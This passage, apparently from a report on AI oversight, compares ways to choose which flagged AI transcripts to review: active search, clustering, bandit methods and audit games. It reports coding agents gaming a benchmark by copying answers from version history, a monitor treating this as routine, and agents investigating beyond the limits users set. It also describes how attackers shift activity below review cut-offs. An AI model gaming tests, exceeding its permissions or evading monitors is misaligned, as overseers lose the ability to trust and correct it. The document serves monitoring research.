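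Pelleg and Moore let the expert sort items into named categories, including harmless ones, and rename or split the categories later. Transcript reviewers could do the same. The label "security student practising on own server" gives the model much more information than "not bad" and helps it separate that group from similar transcripts.

### Looking for sudden crowding

He and Carbonell's method doesn't need a mixture model. For a pool of n items in which a share p belongs to one rare class, it works as follows:

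1. Set K = np, the expected number of rare items.
2. Measure the distance from each item to its Kth nearest neighbour. The smallest of these distances becomes the radius r.
3. Count the items within r of each item.
4. Score each item by the largest difference between its own count and that of any nearby item.
5. Have the expert label the item with the highest score. If it isn't rare, widen the area that counts as nearby and repeat.

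The count jumps at the edge of a tight group inside a smooth background. He and Carbonell prove that if the rare class is compact, the common class is smooth and the pool is large enough, the method will very probably reach an item with at least a one in three chance of being rare. When there are several rare classes, the method uses a radius for each and skips items close to those already labelled.

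They compared the number of labels needed to find every class:

| Pool | Density method | Interleave | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated common items and 10 rare ones | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| 3,000 simulated common items and four rare classes | 5 | 1,190 | 83 |
| Abalone, 20 classes, smallest 0.34% | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Sample of Shuttle, 7 classes, smallest 0.13% | 87 | 140 | 512 |

Interleave did far worse than random selection on the second pool, perhaps because the components for the common class also covered some of the rare items. The two papers' results also conflict on Abalone, where Interleave easily beat random selection in He and Carbonell's test, so neither ranking is a safe guide to a new pool.

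He and Carbonell also gave the density method the number of classes and the share of each. It still worked well when they changed the shares by up to 20%, but a monitoring team might not know the share of an unnamed kind to within a factor of ten. The smoothness assumption is even less realistic. In real traffic, scripts run the same harmless session thousands of times, which creates much sharper jumps in density than ten similar failures would. A team could remove near-duplicates first, but if the ten failures are themselves near-duplicates, only one would remain and there would be no group to detect.

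### Rewarding variety and volume together

Active search can also reward variety. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* mainly uses a logarithm to reduce the credit for repeated finds:

utility = sum of log(1 + number of finds of that kind) over all kinds

The first find of a kind adds 0.69, the tenth 0.10 and the hundredth 0.01. The paper's policy, diversity-aware active search (DAS), adapts the shortcut that ENS uses to plan ahead. When DAS simulates how the team will spend its remaining reviews, it lowers the value of further finds of a kind each time it adds a likely example of that kind.

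One test hid nine rare kinds of compound among 100,000 others and allowed 500 queries:

| Policy | Finds | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, which counts all finds equally | 415 | 13.8 |
| DAS | 269 | 23.4 |

Most of ENS's 415 finds must have come from a few kinds, because an even spread over all nine would have scored about 35. A policy that made the best next choice for variety, without planning further ahead, scored 19.1. Rotating through the kinds and choosing the most likely example of each scored 18.7, which makes rotation a reasonable option for a team that doesn't want to build a planner. He and Carbonell's method scored only 7.2 here. It came close to DAS, with 12.7 against 13.9, in a search for 29 kinds of molecule with 100 queries, which left little room for second and third examples.

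Even with logarithmic credit, a team would not switch to the low band immediately. Suppose all the bad transcripts in the high band are of one kind, and reviewers have already found 40. Another find adds 0.024 credit, so a high-band read with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.0048. A random low-band read has a 1 in 700 chance of finding the unnamed kind, which makes it worth 0.0010. The two values become equal after about 200 finds of the familiar kind, which takes five weeks of greedy review, and only if the team carries its count over from week to week.

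DAS also requires the number of kinds in advance and a probability that each item belongs to each kind. It can divide reads among kinds the team already knows, but the team needs another method to discover new ones.

### Searching for a suspected failure

All these methods rely on label queries, in which the computer picks an item and a person labels it. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) explains why rare classes require many of these queries. Suppose the items lie along a line, and the positives fill one unknown interval covering 0.1% of it. A learner that can only use label queries needs on the order of 1,000 of them to find its first positive, because almost every item is negative. It can then find each end of the interval by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten labels per end.

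A search query gets that single positive directly, by asking a person to go and find one. Someone building a hate-speech filter can easily find examples with a web search, while a random batch of text would probably contain none. In the formal version, the searcher looks for an example that every rule still consistent with the labels gets wrong. If there is one, the learner moves on to more complex rules and refines them with label queries. When labels are free of errors, the number of searches is at most

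k + log₂(1/ε),

where k is the complexity of the correct rule and ε is the error rate the learner will accept. If the positives fill five separate intervals and ε is 0.1%, about 15 searches are enough.

Search queries suit transcript review. A reviewer who suspects that coding agents are copying answers from a project's version history can search the logs for the command that displays that history, and may have a confirmed case within minutes. The theory assumes that a searcher always finds a counterexample if one exists, but a reviewer who finds nothing may have searched for the wrong words. A team should exclude transcripts found this way from its estimates of missed harm, as it would other hand-picked transcripts.

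The reviewer needs a suspicion to start from, and an AI system can suggest one. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents called scouts to read a sample of agent logs and propose patterns. Other agents then test each pattern on every log and report how common it is. One finding might be that in 84% of wrong answers that used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. Experts who used the system's reports to improve the software around an agent raised the agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points using the best alternative system.

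Those experts were looking for faults common enough to lower an agent's score. The scouts may never see rarer ones. A sample of 50 low-band transcripts has only about a 7% chance of including any of the ten unnamed cases.

### Reading one transcript from each cluster

A team with no specific failure in mind can sort transcripts into clusters and read one from each. It first turns each transcript, or a summary of it, into an embedding. K-means, a common clustering method, then places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings. It assigns each transcript to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its transcripts' embeddings, and repeats these two steps until little changes.

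Suppose the team sorts the 7,000 low-band transcripts into 100 clusters and reads one at random from each. That takes half the weekly budget and costs about 20 expected finds in the high band. The chance of finding at least one of the ten unnamed cases depends almost entirely on where they land:

| Where the ten cases are | Chance of finding one in 100 reads |
|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 100% |
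| Together in a cluster of 20 | 50% |
| Together in a cluster of 70 | 14% |
| Together in a cluster of 700 | 1.4% |
| In ten different clusters of 70 | 13% |
| No clustering, 100 random reads | 13% |

If the ten cases are in an average cluster, which holds 70 transcripts, clustering gains the team almost nothing. In a large cluster, the cases are much harder to find than they would be by random reading. Smaller clusters would tend to be purer, but if they averaged ten transcripts each, the team would need 700 reads to cover the low band.

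Which transcript the team opens also matters. The transcript nearest the cluster's centre is the most typical, so it would probably be ordinary if the ten cases were a minority. Interleave, which chooses the worst-fitting item, would do better if the ten cases lay at the cluster's edge.

Covering the pool evenly is not enough to find rare concepts. Coleman and colleagues tried a method that spreads its choices as widely as possible, and it never outperformed random sampling because rare concepts occupy so little of the pool.

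### What clustering has found in AI logs

Anthropic has used clustering to look for misuse since at least 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises conversations, clusters the summaries with k-means and gives each cluster a title. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

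Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find gaps in Anthropic's existing classifiers. They had a model rate conversations for concern, then looked for clusters with high ratings but few classifier flags. For instance, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content. This comparison would help a monitoring team decide which clusters to read first, though it can only reveal harms that the rating model detects.

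*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for behaviour that is common in one group of agent logs and rare in others. The system summarises each action without its project-specific details, embeds the summaries and maps them in two dimensions. It then suggests an order for review, favouring actions that are distinctive to one group and unlike those it has already suggested.

The tool found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. A monitor could miss this kind of exploit. In a similar case on another coding test, Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through the version history. Claude called this "a routine investigation step" and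 identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue.

They also measured how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour:

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread as widely as possible | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Standard clustering method (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
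| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Spreading reads widely also did worse than random selection here. The clustering method did worse than random selection on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues had used the true answers to choose its best setting for each test.

Comparing groups seems the most promising of these ideas for transcript review. A team could compare a new model with the old one, or this week with last week. If all ten unnamed cases came from a new model that produced 500 of the low-band transcripts, they would make up 2% of those 500 and none of the rest. That is about as common as the version-history commands in the SWE-bench test. If every model failed in the same way, the comparison would not reveal the failure.

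The team can also add a newly discovered kind of failure to the monitor's instructions, but should test the result. Adding six examples found with Hodoscope helped two weaker monitors detect cheating on ImpossibleBench. But the catch rate of a stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-positive rate, possibly because the examples narrowed what it looked for.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a company's system that clusters the individual steps of agent runs. In one of its five cases from real use, a cluster revealed agents investigating things outside the limits users had set. Each run had completed its task, so the problem wasn't visible in the outcomes. The cases are anecdotes, and *Taxi* doesn't report how many clusters people read without finding anything useful.

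The number of kinds of failure may itself be a problem. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures of AI agents in generated test environments and produced 536 descriptions of how they failed. Even if clustering separated these kinds perfectly, reading one example of each would take more than two and a half weeks of the example team's budget, though some of the distinctions may be too fine to matter.

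### Failures that don't stand out

Some failures look just like normal work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an agent that skips a required safety check leaves a log of ordinary text and ordinary tool use, so detectors that look for oddly shaped runs may miss it. An attacker can also disguise misuse as ordinary use. In *Rare geometries*, Kvinge, Farnell and colleagues (2019) recognise rare items mixed in with common ones by the geometric shape the rare items form together. Their method needs several labelled examples to estimate that shape, and perhaps ten or more if the shape is complicated. By then the team would already have found every unnamed case in the example week.

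In other cases the failure is distinctive but the embedding hides it. When Dar clustered the steps of agents checking code for security flaws, the embeddings grouped them by what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms. Text patterns written to capture the agents' actions grouped the same steps by behaviour. Summarising the steps before embedding them can help. Hodoscope's first hit on SWE-bench came after three actions with summaries and after 31 without them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes embeddings whose dimensions correspond to recognisable concepts, so that an analyst can cluster by some and ignore others, though the analyst still has to guess which ones matter.

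Clusters also go out of date. Taxi can assign new steps to existing clusters, which takes little compute, but a new kind of failure could then be put in a cluster that the team has already judged harmless. A team should rebuild its clusters from time to time, especially when it releases a new model.

Privacy rules can remove small groups. Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. That minimum would remove the ten unnamed cases even if they formed a perfect cluster. Anthropic drops the minimum for its safety work and restricts who can see the results. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects only patterns across many conversations.

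Most of what stands out is harmless. Dar looked at the agent runs with the most unusual sequences of steps and found that most had examined test files or configuration and correctly concluded that the code was not in production. If transcripts were like Pelleg and Moore's sky survey, where 99% of the anomalies are dull, a team reading anomalies at random would open about 100 for each useful one. Pelleg and Moore reduce that number by naming the harmless kinds as they come up.

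## Learning where to look week by week: bandit methods

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs a person can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to decide how long to keep trying the others before settling on the one that has paid best. A review team makes the same kind of choice every week when it decides where to look, and the payoff of each read is the value of what the reviewer finds.

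The options a bandit method chooses among can be score bands, clusters or single transcripts. Bands and clusters get new transcripts every week, so a team can record how often reviewing each has turned up a real problem. A single transcript is worth reading only once, so a team that treats transcripts as the options needs a model that applies what it learns from one transcript to others with similar features. Researchers call this a structured or contextual bandit. Active search also uses such a model, but it plans for a fixed pool of transcripts, while bandit methods suit a continuing stream.

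### Regret

Researchers judge a bandit method by its regret:

regret = payoff from choosing the best single option every time − payoff from the options actually chosen

If each bad transcript counts as 1, the high band is the best option in the example week, at 0.2 finds per read. Each read in the middle band adds 0.18 to the regret, and each read in the low band adds 0.198. A team that reads 200 random flagged transcripts has a regret of about 37 finds.

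Some regret is unavoidable, because the team has to try the worse options to learn that they are worse. With a good method, regret grows more slowly than the number of reads, so the average regret per read shrinks. If regret grows with the square root of the number of reads, a team that reads 100 times as many transcripts has ten times the regret.

### Choosing the next read

Suppose the team has found 20 bad transcripts in 100 reads of the high band, one in 50 reads of the middle band and none in 25 reads of the low band. Three standard rules use these records differently:

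| Band | Reads so far | Found bad | Epsilon-greedy: chance of the next read | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling: chance of the next read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 93.3% | 0.52 | 99.4% |
| Middle | 50 | 1 | 3.3% | 0.47 | 0.1% |
| Low | 25 | 0 | 3.3% | 0.64 | 0.5% |

Under epsilon-greedy, the team reads from the band with the best record, except that with a small probability ε it picks a band at random. The table uses an ε of 0.1. Over 200 reads, this exploration reduces the number of finds by about 2.5. Unless the team lowers ε over time, that loss recurs every week, however much the team has learned.

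The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each band's record:

score = share found bad + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of reads so far (175) and n is the number in that band. The team reads from the band with the highest score, which is now the low band, although nothing bad has turned up there. It would take 14 more clean reads to bring the low band's score below the high band's. This is very cautious, because by the rule of three, 25 clean reads already suggest that less than 12% of the low band is bad. Grant and Leslie (2021) note in *Apple Tasting Revisited* that UCB methods can be too conservative in practice and compete well only over very long runs.

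Thompson sampling starts with a probability distribution for each band's share of bad transcripts and updates it after every verdict. To choose the next transcript, the team draws a random number from each distribution and reads from the band with the highest draw. If the draws are 0.22 for the high band and 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two, the team reads from the high band. In the table, the team began by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With these records, only about one read in 170 would go outside the high band, which fits the finding of Revelas and colleagues that Thompson sampling can be slow to learn low fraud rates.

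Over a year of 10,400 reads, UCB would send nearly 700 to the middle and low bands and lose about 130 of 2,080 possible finds. About 320 of those reads would be in the low band, giving the team a 36% chance of opening at least one unnamed case. All three rules end up sending most reads to the high band, where greedy review started. They are more useful when the team doesn't have a reliable ranking, such as when it has to divide reads among several new products whose flagged transcripts have similar scores.

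### Apple tasting

Bandit theory has a branch for one-sided feedback. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a learner who accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether an item was good only after accepting it. Grant and Leslie's version is closer to transcript review. A worker at a packing plant wants to taste the rotten apples, to keep them off the market, and leave the good ones alone, because a tasted apple can't be sold. In transcript review, tasting an apple corresponds to reading a transcript.

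The main result shows what one-sided feedback costs. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ needless reads and M₋ misses if it learned the truth about every transcript. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report that the original work converts it into one that learns only from the transcripts it reads, with an expected number of mistakes over T transcripts of at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

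The second term comes from a trade-off between needless reads and misses. If the learner reads a random share p of the transcripts it classifies as innocent, it makes up to pT needless reads. Each error in its model causes 1/p misses on average before a random read exposes it, which adds M₋/p misses. The total is smallest when p = √(M₋/T). With 10,000 transcripts and an M₋ of 4, p is 2%, and the learner makes up to 200 extra needless reads and 200 misses. If M₊ is 100, the limit on mistakes is 500, compared with 104 under full feedback.

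One-sided feedback hurts most when bad transcripts are the exception. Suppose there are unlimited kinds of transcripts and only one kind is bad. With full feedback, a learner that assumes every transcript is innocent makes one mistake and then knows which kind is bad. Raman and colleagues show that if the learner gets feedback only on the transcripts it reads, its expected number of mistakes grows with √T. In the reverse case, where only one kind is innocent, the learner reads everything until it meets that kind and makes only one mistake.

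These results assume that transcripts arrive in an order the learner can't control, but a review team can choose which of a week's flags to take next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study this setting in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. They prove that when some rule available to the learner is exactly right, the number of mistakes over n items stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly with √n, or grows in proportion to n. Choosing the order helps with some problems, but mistakes still grow roughly with √n when any one of an unlimited number of kinds of item could be the only bad one, as with unnamed failures.

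Exploration does not have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that if at least one available rule is exactly right, a learner that never randomises can succeed wherever a randomising one can. A team still needs random selection for unbiased estimates of what it missed.

Apple tasting also has no fixed budget. In Grant and Leslie's model, each review and each missed case carries a loss. If the loss from a missed case is 100 times the loss from a review, the best policy is to review everything with more than a 1% chance of being bad. In the example week, that means all 3,000 transcripts in the high and middle bands. A team that can read only 200 has to skip most of them, even if it knows they are worth reading.

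### Tax audits that raise revenue and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits go mainly to returns that look risky, in order to collect unpaid tax. The National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. The IRS uses these research audits to train its risk model and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it put at $441 billion. The sample has been shrinking, and critics object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong.

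Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether a single set of audits could do both jobs. They treated each return as an option that the agency can choose only once, with the extra tax found as the payoff. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. Train a model on past audits and predict the payoff from each new return.
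2. If desired, reserve part of the budget for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. Transform the remaining predictions with a function that keeps their order. A setting called α controls how strongly the result favours high predictions.
4. Group returns with similar transformed predictions into bins.
5. Give each bin a probability in proportion to its average transformed prediction.
6. Draw a bin, then draw a return at random from that bin, and repeat until the budget runs out.
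7. When the audit results arrive, use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the average payoff across all returns, then retrain the model.

A further setting guarantees each bin a minimum probability. In the example week, if the three bands are the bins and the team uses the scores unchanged, the high band gets about 180 of the 200 reads, the middle band 18 and the low band two. The team expects about 36 finds, but its estimate of the number of bad transcripts in the flagged pool (actually 164) has a standard error of about 250. With a minimum of 10% per bin, the split becomes 160, 20 and 20. The team then expects four fewer finds, but the standard error falls to about 106.

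Henderson and colleagues tested the method by replaying research audits from 2006 to 2014, where the outcome of every return was already known. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used 500 items of information from each return. In each simulated year, a policy chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The first two years' choices were random. The researchers repeated the exercise on 20 different subsets of the data:

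| Policy | Revenue | Audits that changed nothing | Average error (bias) | Spread of error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3m | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
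| Adaptive bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The error columns show the error in the estimated average payoff across all returns. An audit counts as changing nothing if it found less than $200. Except for random selection, the policies' revenues differ only within statistical error, so measurement reduced revenue little, if at all. Choosing all the audits greedily and estimating the tax gap from the model produced an average error of about 16%.

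The unbiased estimates were noisy, though. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error was about 10% for epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate, 15% for random audits and 25% to 31% for adaptive bin sampling. A team that needs one figure for this quarter might reasonably prefer the model's estimate. Averaging over several years would reduce the noise in the unbiased estimates but not the model's bias, which can't be measured without some random audits. Henderson and colleagues say that many public purposes require estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased.

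Greedy selection raised the most revenue, perhaps because it explored by accident. The model made mistakes, the mix of returns changed each year, and the pool was itself a stratified random sample. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population. UCB audited more people with high incomes without collecting more, because it explores where the model's errors are larger, and they were larger for those returns. It could likewise send transcript reviewers back to ambiguous sessions that remain just as ambiguous after many reads.

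The tax data differ from transcripts in two ways that favour the method. Nearly half of the random audits found something, compared with 1.6% of random reads in the example's flagged pool. Because the study replayed old audits, taxpayers also couldn't respond to the new policies.

### Customs inspections when trade changes

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested exploration on import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew which imports were fraudulent and could simulate much lighter inspection. They started with a month of labelled records, reduced the inspection rate from 100% to 10% over several weeks, and retrained the fraud model every week on whatever the simulated officers had inspected. One policy inspected the most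 suspicious imports. The other spent 90% of its inspections on those and 10% on random imports:

| Country | Imports | Share fraudulent | Revenue, most suspicious only | Revenue, with 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million over four years | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million over five years | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million over five years | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

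The revenue columns give 13-week moving averages as a share of the most any policy could have collected with the same number of inspections.

In country T, trade patterns changed and the greedy model didn't adapt well. In one class of goods, for example, a new supplier country overtook the two that had dominated. The greedy policy repeatedly inspected the same 1,392 importers, while the mixed policy inspected more than 8,700. About 62% of the greedy policy's inspections were of imports that the mixed policy did not inspect, and only 5.9% of those imports were fraudulent, a lower rate than in the country's imports as a whole. Over five years, the mixed policy caught more than twice as many frauds and collected three times as much revenue as the greedy policy.

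One importer had made 59 declarations since 2015, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory inspection caught a fraud in August 2017. The retrained model detected later frauds by the same importer, including one that led to $2,387 in extra tax, but the greedy policy never caught any of them.

Exploring reduced short-term revenue only slightly. In a test on one year of artificial records, the greedy policy collected 30.3% of the possible revenue and the mixed policies collected 28.7% to 29.2%. More sophisticated ways of choosing the exploratory tenth made little difference. In country T, the best of them raised revenue from 56.7% to 57.7%.

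The right amount of exploration varied much more. At week 120, the best share was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler fraud model and added a country, C. It found that pure greedy selection was best in M and N, while exploring 10% was best in T and 20% in C. In C, greedy selection had led until 2018, so a trial that ended before then would have favoured the wrong policy.

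A review team will probably learn more slowly than these simulations suggest. In country T, exploration uncovered about nine frauds a week, but a team that read 20 randomly chosen flagged transcripts a week would find a bad one only about every three weeks, and it would usually be of a familiar kind. Labels are scarce in real customs work too. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of 90 countries physically inspect less than 5% of shipments, and that standard fraud models became much less accurate in tests when fewer than 30% of transactions had labels.

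### Letting a bandit decide how much to explore

Mai and colleagues also tried to learn the best exploration share week by week. They used a variant of EXP3, a bandit rule for payoffs that may change in any way, to choose among 21 shares from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points.

EXP3 gives each option a weight and chooses options with probabilities roughly in proportion to their weights. It also reserves a small chance for every option. After each choice, it updates the chosen option:

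new weight = old weight × e^(η × payoff / p)

Here p is the probability with which the rule chose that option, and η is a learning rate. Dividing by p compensates for how seldom the rule tries some options. Suppose the three score bands start with equal chances and η is 0.1. If the team reads from the high band and finds a bad transcript, payoff / p is 3, the band's weight rises by 35%, and its chance goes from 33% to 40%. But if the low band's chance had fallen to 2%, finding one bad transcript there would multiply its weight by 148 and raise its chance to about 75%. A smaller η reduces these jumps but also slows learning.

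Mai and colleagues compared the bandit with a drift score, which measures how far the new imports differ from those of the previous four weeks. The drift score can set the exploration share by itself, or it can restrict the bandit to shares within 25 percentage points of the score. The table shows average precision as a percentage of the highest possible:

| Country | Most suspicious only | Bandit alone | Drift score alone | Drift score and bandit |
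|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 27.8 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| T | 14.4 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| M | 65.5 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| N | 79.5 | 52.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

The bandit alone did worse than greedy selection in three of the four countries. With 21 options and about 200 weeks of data, it could try each option only about ten times. It was also rewarded for that week's precision, which falls immediately when officers explore, while the benefit of a better model comes later. The drift score avoids both problems because it needs no verdicts. A review team could compare this week's transcripts with last month's and explore more when they differ. But in countries M and N, even the combined method did worse than never exploring.

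### Rare finds, late verdicts and model updates

Bandit methods learn from differences in reward, and for rare harms those differences take a very long time to show. Suppose one unnamed case is worth 200 familiar finds. The low band then averages about 0.29 per read, compared with 0.2 for the high band, so it is the better choice. But a team that reads 200 low-band transcripts has a 75% chance of finding no unnamed case. It would need about 7,700 reads, or 38 weeks of the full budget, to reduce the standard error of the low band's average reward to the size of the difference between the bands. By then it would probably have found several unnamed cases, and the later ones would no longer be worth 200 finds each.

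Delayed verdicts matter most for rules that don't randomise. If the example team chooses all 200 reads on Monday from the records above, the UCB formula gives the low band the highest score every time. All the reads go there, and the team expects 0.4 finds instead of 40. The team can avoid this by adding each read to the band's count when it is assigned, before the verdict arrives. Thompson sampling draws new numbers for each read, so it can spread the reads across bands even without new verdicts.

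Old records can also mislead a team after a model update. One remedy is to multiply all past counts by 0.9 each week, so that together they carry the weight of about ten weeks of reading. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system, now used in online retail, that similarly discounts old evidence to keep up with changing tactics. The system also prepares a set of good solutions in advance, in case the number of human investigators changes.

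Discounting old records has a drawback when bad transcripts are rare, because the few past finds soon count for very little. With a weekly discount of 0.9, a find from six months ago counts as only 0.06 of a find. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) warns that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. A team can discount old records when it estimates this week's rates but keep confirmed kinds of harm in the monitor's instructions permanently.

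More exploration can delay the detection of a change. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulated a large change that affected 1% of the possible inputs. In one test problem, detection took about 18 steps on average with an exploration rate of 0.2 and 25 steps with a rate of 0.8. The lower rate probably helped because it left more checks for places that already looked unusual.

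### Why low regret does not stop an opponent who reacts

EXP3's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even if an opponent has set the payoffs to make learning as hard as possible. Regret compares the team's finds with what the best fixed option would have found against the same attacks. This makes the guarantee less useful for security work if attackers watch what the team does, because a different review policy would then have led to different attacks.

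Suppose the example team reads only the high band, and attackers notice that high-scoring sessions lead to bans. They rewrite their requests, which moves 85 of the 100 bad transcripts in the high band to the low band. The team now finds six a week. Drawing transcripts in proportion to their original scores would find only about five against the attackers' new behaviour, so the team has no regret about rejecting that policy. But suppose the attackers would not have rewritten their requests if the team had drawn in proportion to score from the start. Then the team would still be finding 26 a week, 20 more than it finds now, even though its regret is zero.

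In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) define policy regret, which compares the team's results with what a fixed choice would have achieved if the opponent had reacted to that choice throughout. They prove that if the opponent has unlimited memory, no bandit method can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An attacker who has learned to avoid high scores may do so permanently, and the team can't go back and choose differently.

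Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes a technique that groups rounds into blocks longer than the opponent's memory and treats each block as a single round. If attackers respond only to the past week's bans, a team could keep each policy for four weeks and compare the results. But it would get only 13 comparisons a year and would have to guess how long attackers remember.

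*Strategic Apple Tasting* studies one-sided feedback when people change the features they show to get a better decision. It defines regret as how much worse the learner does than the best fixed policy would have done if everyone had shown their true features. If people arrive at random, regret grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of decisions. If an adversary chooses who arrives, the paper's guarantee weakens to about T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With ten features and 10,000 decisions, these rates give about 100 and 4,600, ignoring constants.

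## Randomising reviews against an opponent who knows the policy

Bandit methods learn from what an opponent has already done, whereas an audit game assumes the opponent will study the inspector's policy and choose the best reply to it. The inspector looks for the policy that works best under that assumption.

Greedy review does badly by this standard because it is predictable. Anyone who knows the cut-off and can stay below it avoids review, even if the monitor flags them. In the example week, 9,800 flagged transcripts and all the unflagged traffic fall below the cut-off. A larger budget would lower the cut-off, but everything below it would still go unreviewed.

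### The audit game

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, use the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital sets a probability of auditing each target and a punishment x for anyone it catches. The employee knows these numbers, but not which target the hospital will actually audit, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, because one side commits to a policy and the other responds. An employee who attacks target i can expect

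pᵢ × (payoff if audited − x) + (1 − pᵢ) × (payoff if not audited),

where pᵢ is the probability of an audit. In the basic model, the hospital can audit only one target, so the probabilities add up to 1. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several inspections, each covering at most one target. A team with 200 reviews can therefore assign probabilities that add up to 200.

Punishment also has a downside in this model, because heavy fines make people fearful and they work less well. In transcript review, some of the harm would fall on innocent users. If reviewers condemned 1% of the innocent transcripts they read, about two innocent users a week would receive the penalty, however severe it was.

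Blocki and colleagues show that the best policy is usually simple. The hospital audits each target just enough to make it no more attractive than the one the employee will attack. It doesn't audit targets that would be less attractive even without an audit, because the employee already prefers to attack elsewhere.

### How likely a review has to be

Suppose an attempt gains the opponent v if nobody reviews it and costs them c if somebody does. If the probability of review is p, the expected payoff is (1 − p)v − pc. The attempt stops being worthwhile when

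p ≥ v / (v + c).

If the penalty is equal to the gain, the team has to review half of all attempts. If it spreads 200 reviews evenly over 10,000 flagged transcripts, each transcript has a 2% chance of being reviewed, and the penalty has to be at least 49 times the gain.

Few real penalties are that large. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, cite China's export control authority, which fines companies five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. In their model, offenders keep their gains and pay the fine, so the threshold is v/c. A fine of ten times the gain deters people if the authority audits 10% of cases, but if it audits only 2%, the fine would have to be 50 times the gain. This version fits transcript review better when the reviewer reads a session after the user has got what they wanted.

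Reviewers also miss some bad transcripts. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) accounts for missed violations in an inspection game, a type of model first developed for arms-control treaties. If a reviewer recognises a bad transcript with probability s, the threshold becomes v / (s(v + c)). If reviewers catch 80% of the bad transcripts they read and each transcript has a 2% chance of review, the penalty has to be about 62 times the gain to deter the opponent.

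The team is in a much better position if the opponent has to try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being reviewed, the chance of at least one review in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, this chance passes 50% after 35 attempts and 90% after 114. Suppose a project pays off only after 35 flagged sessions, and a review of any one of them would end it. The project then has a 49% chance of success, so a penalty about equal to its total value is enough to deter the opponent.

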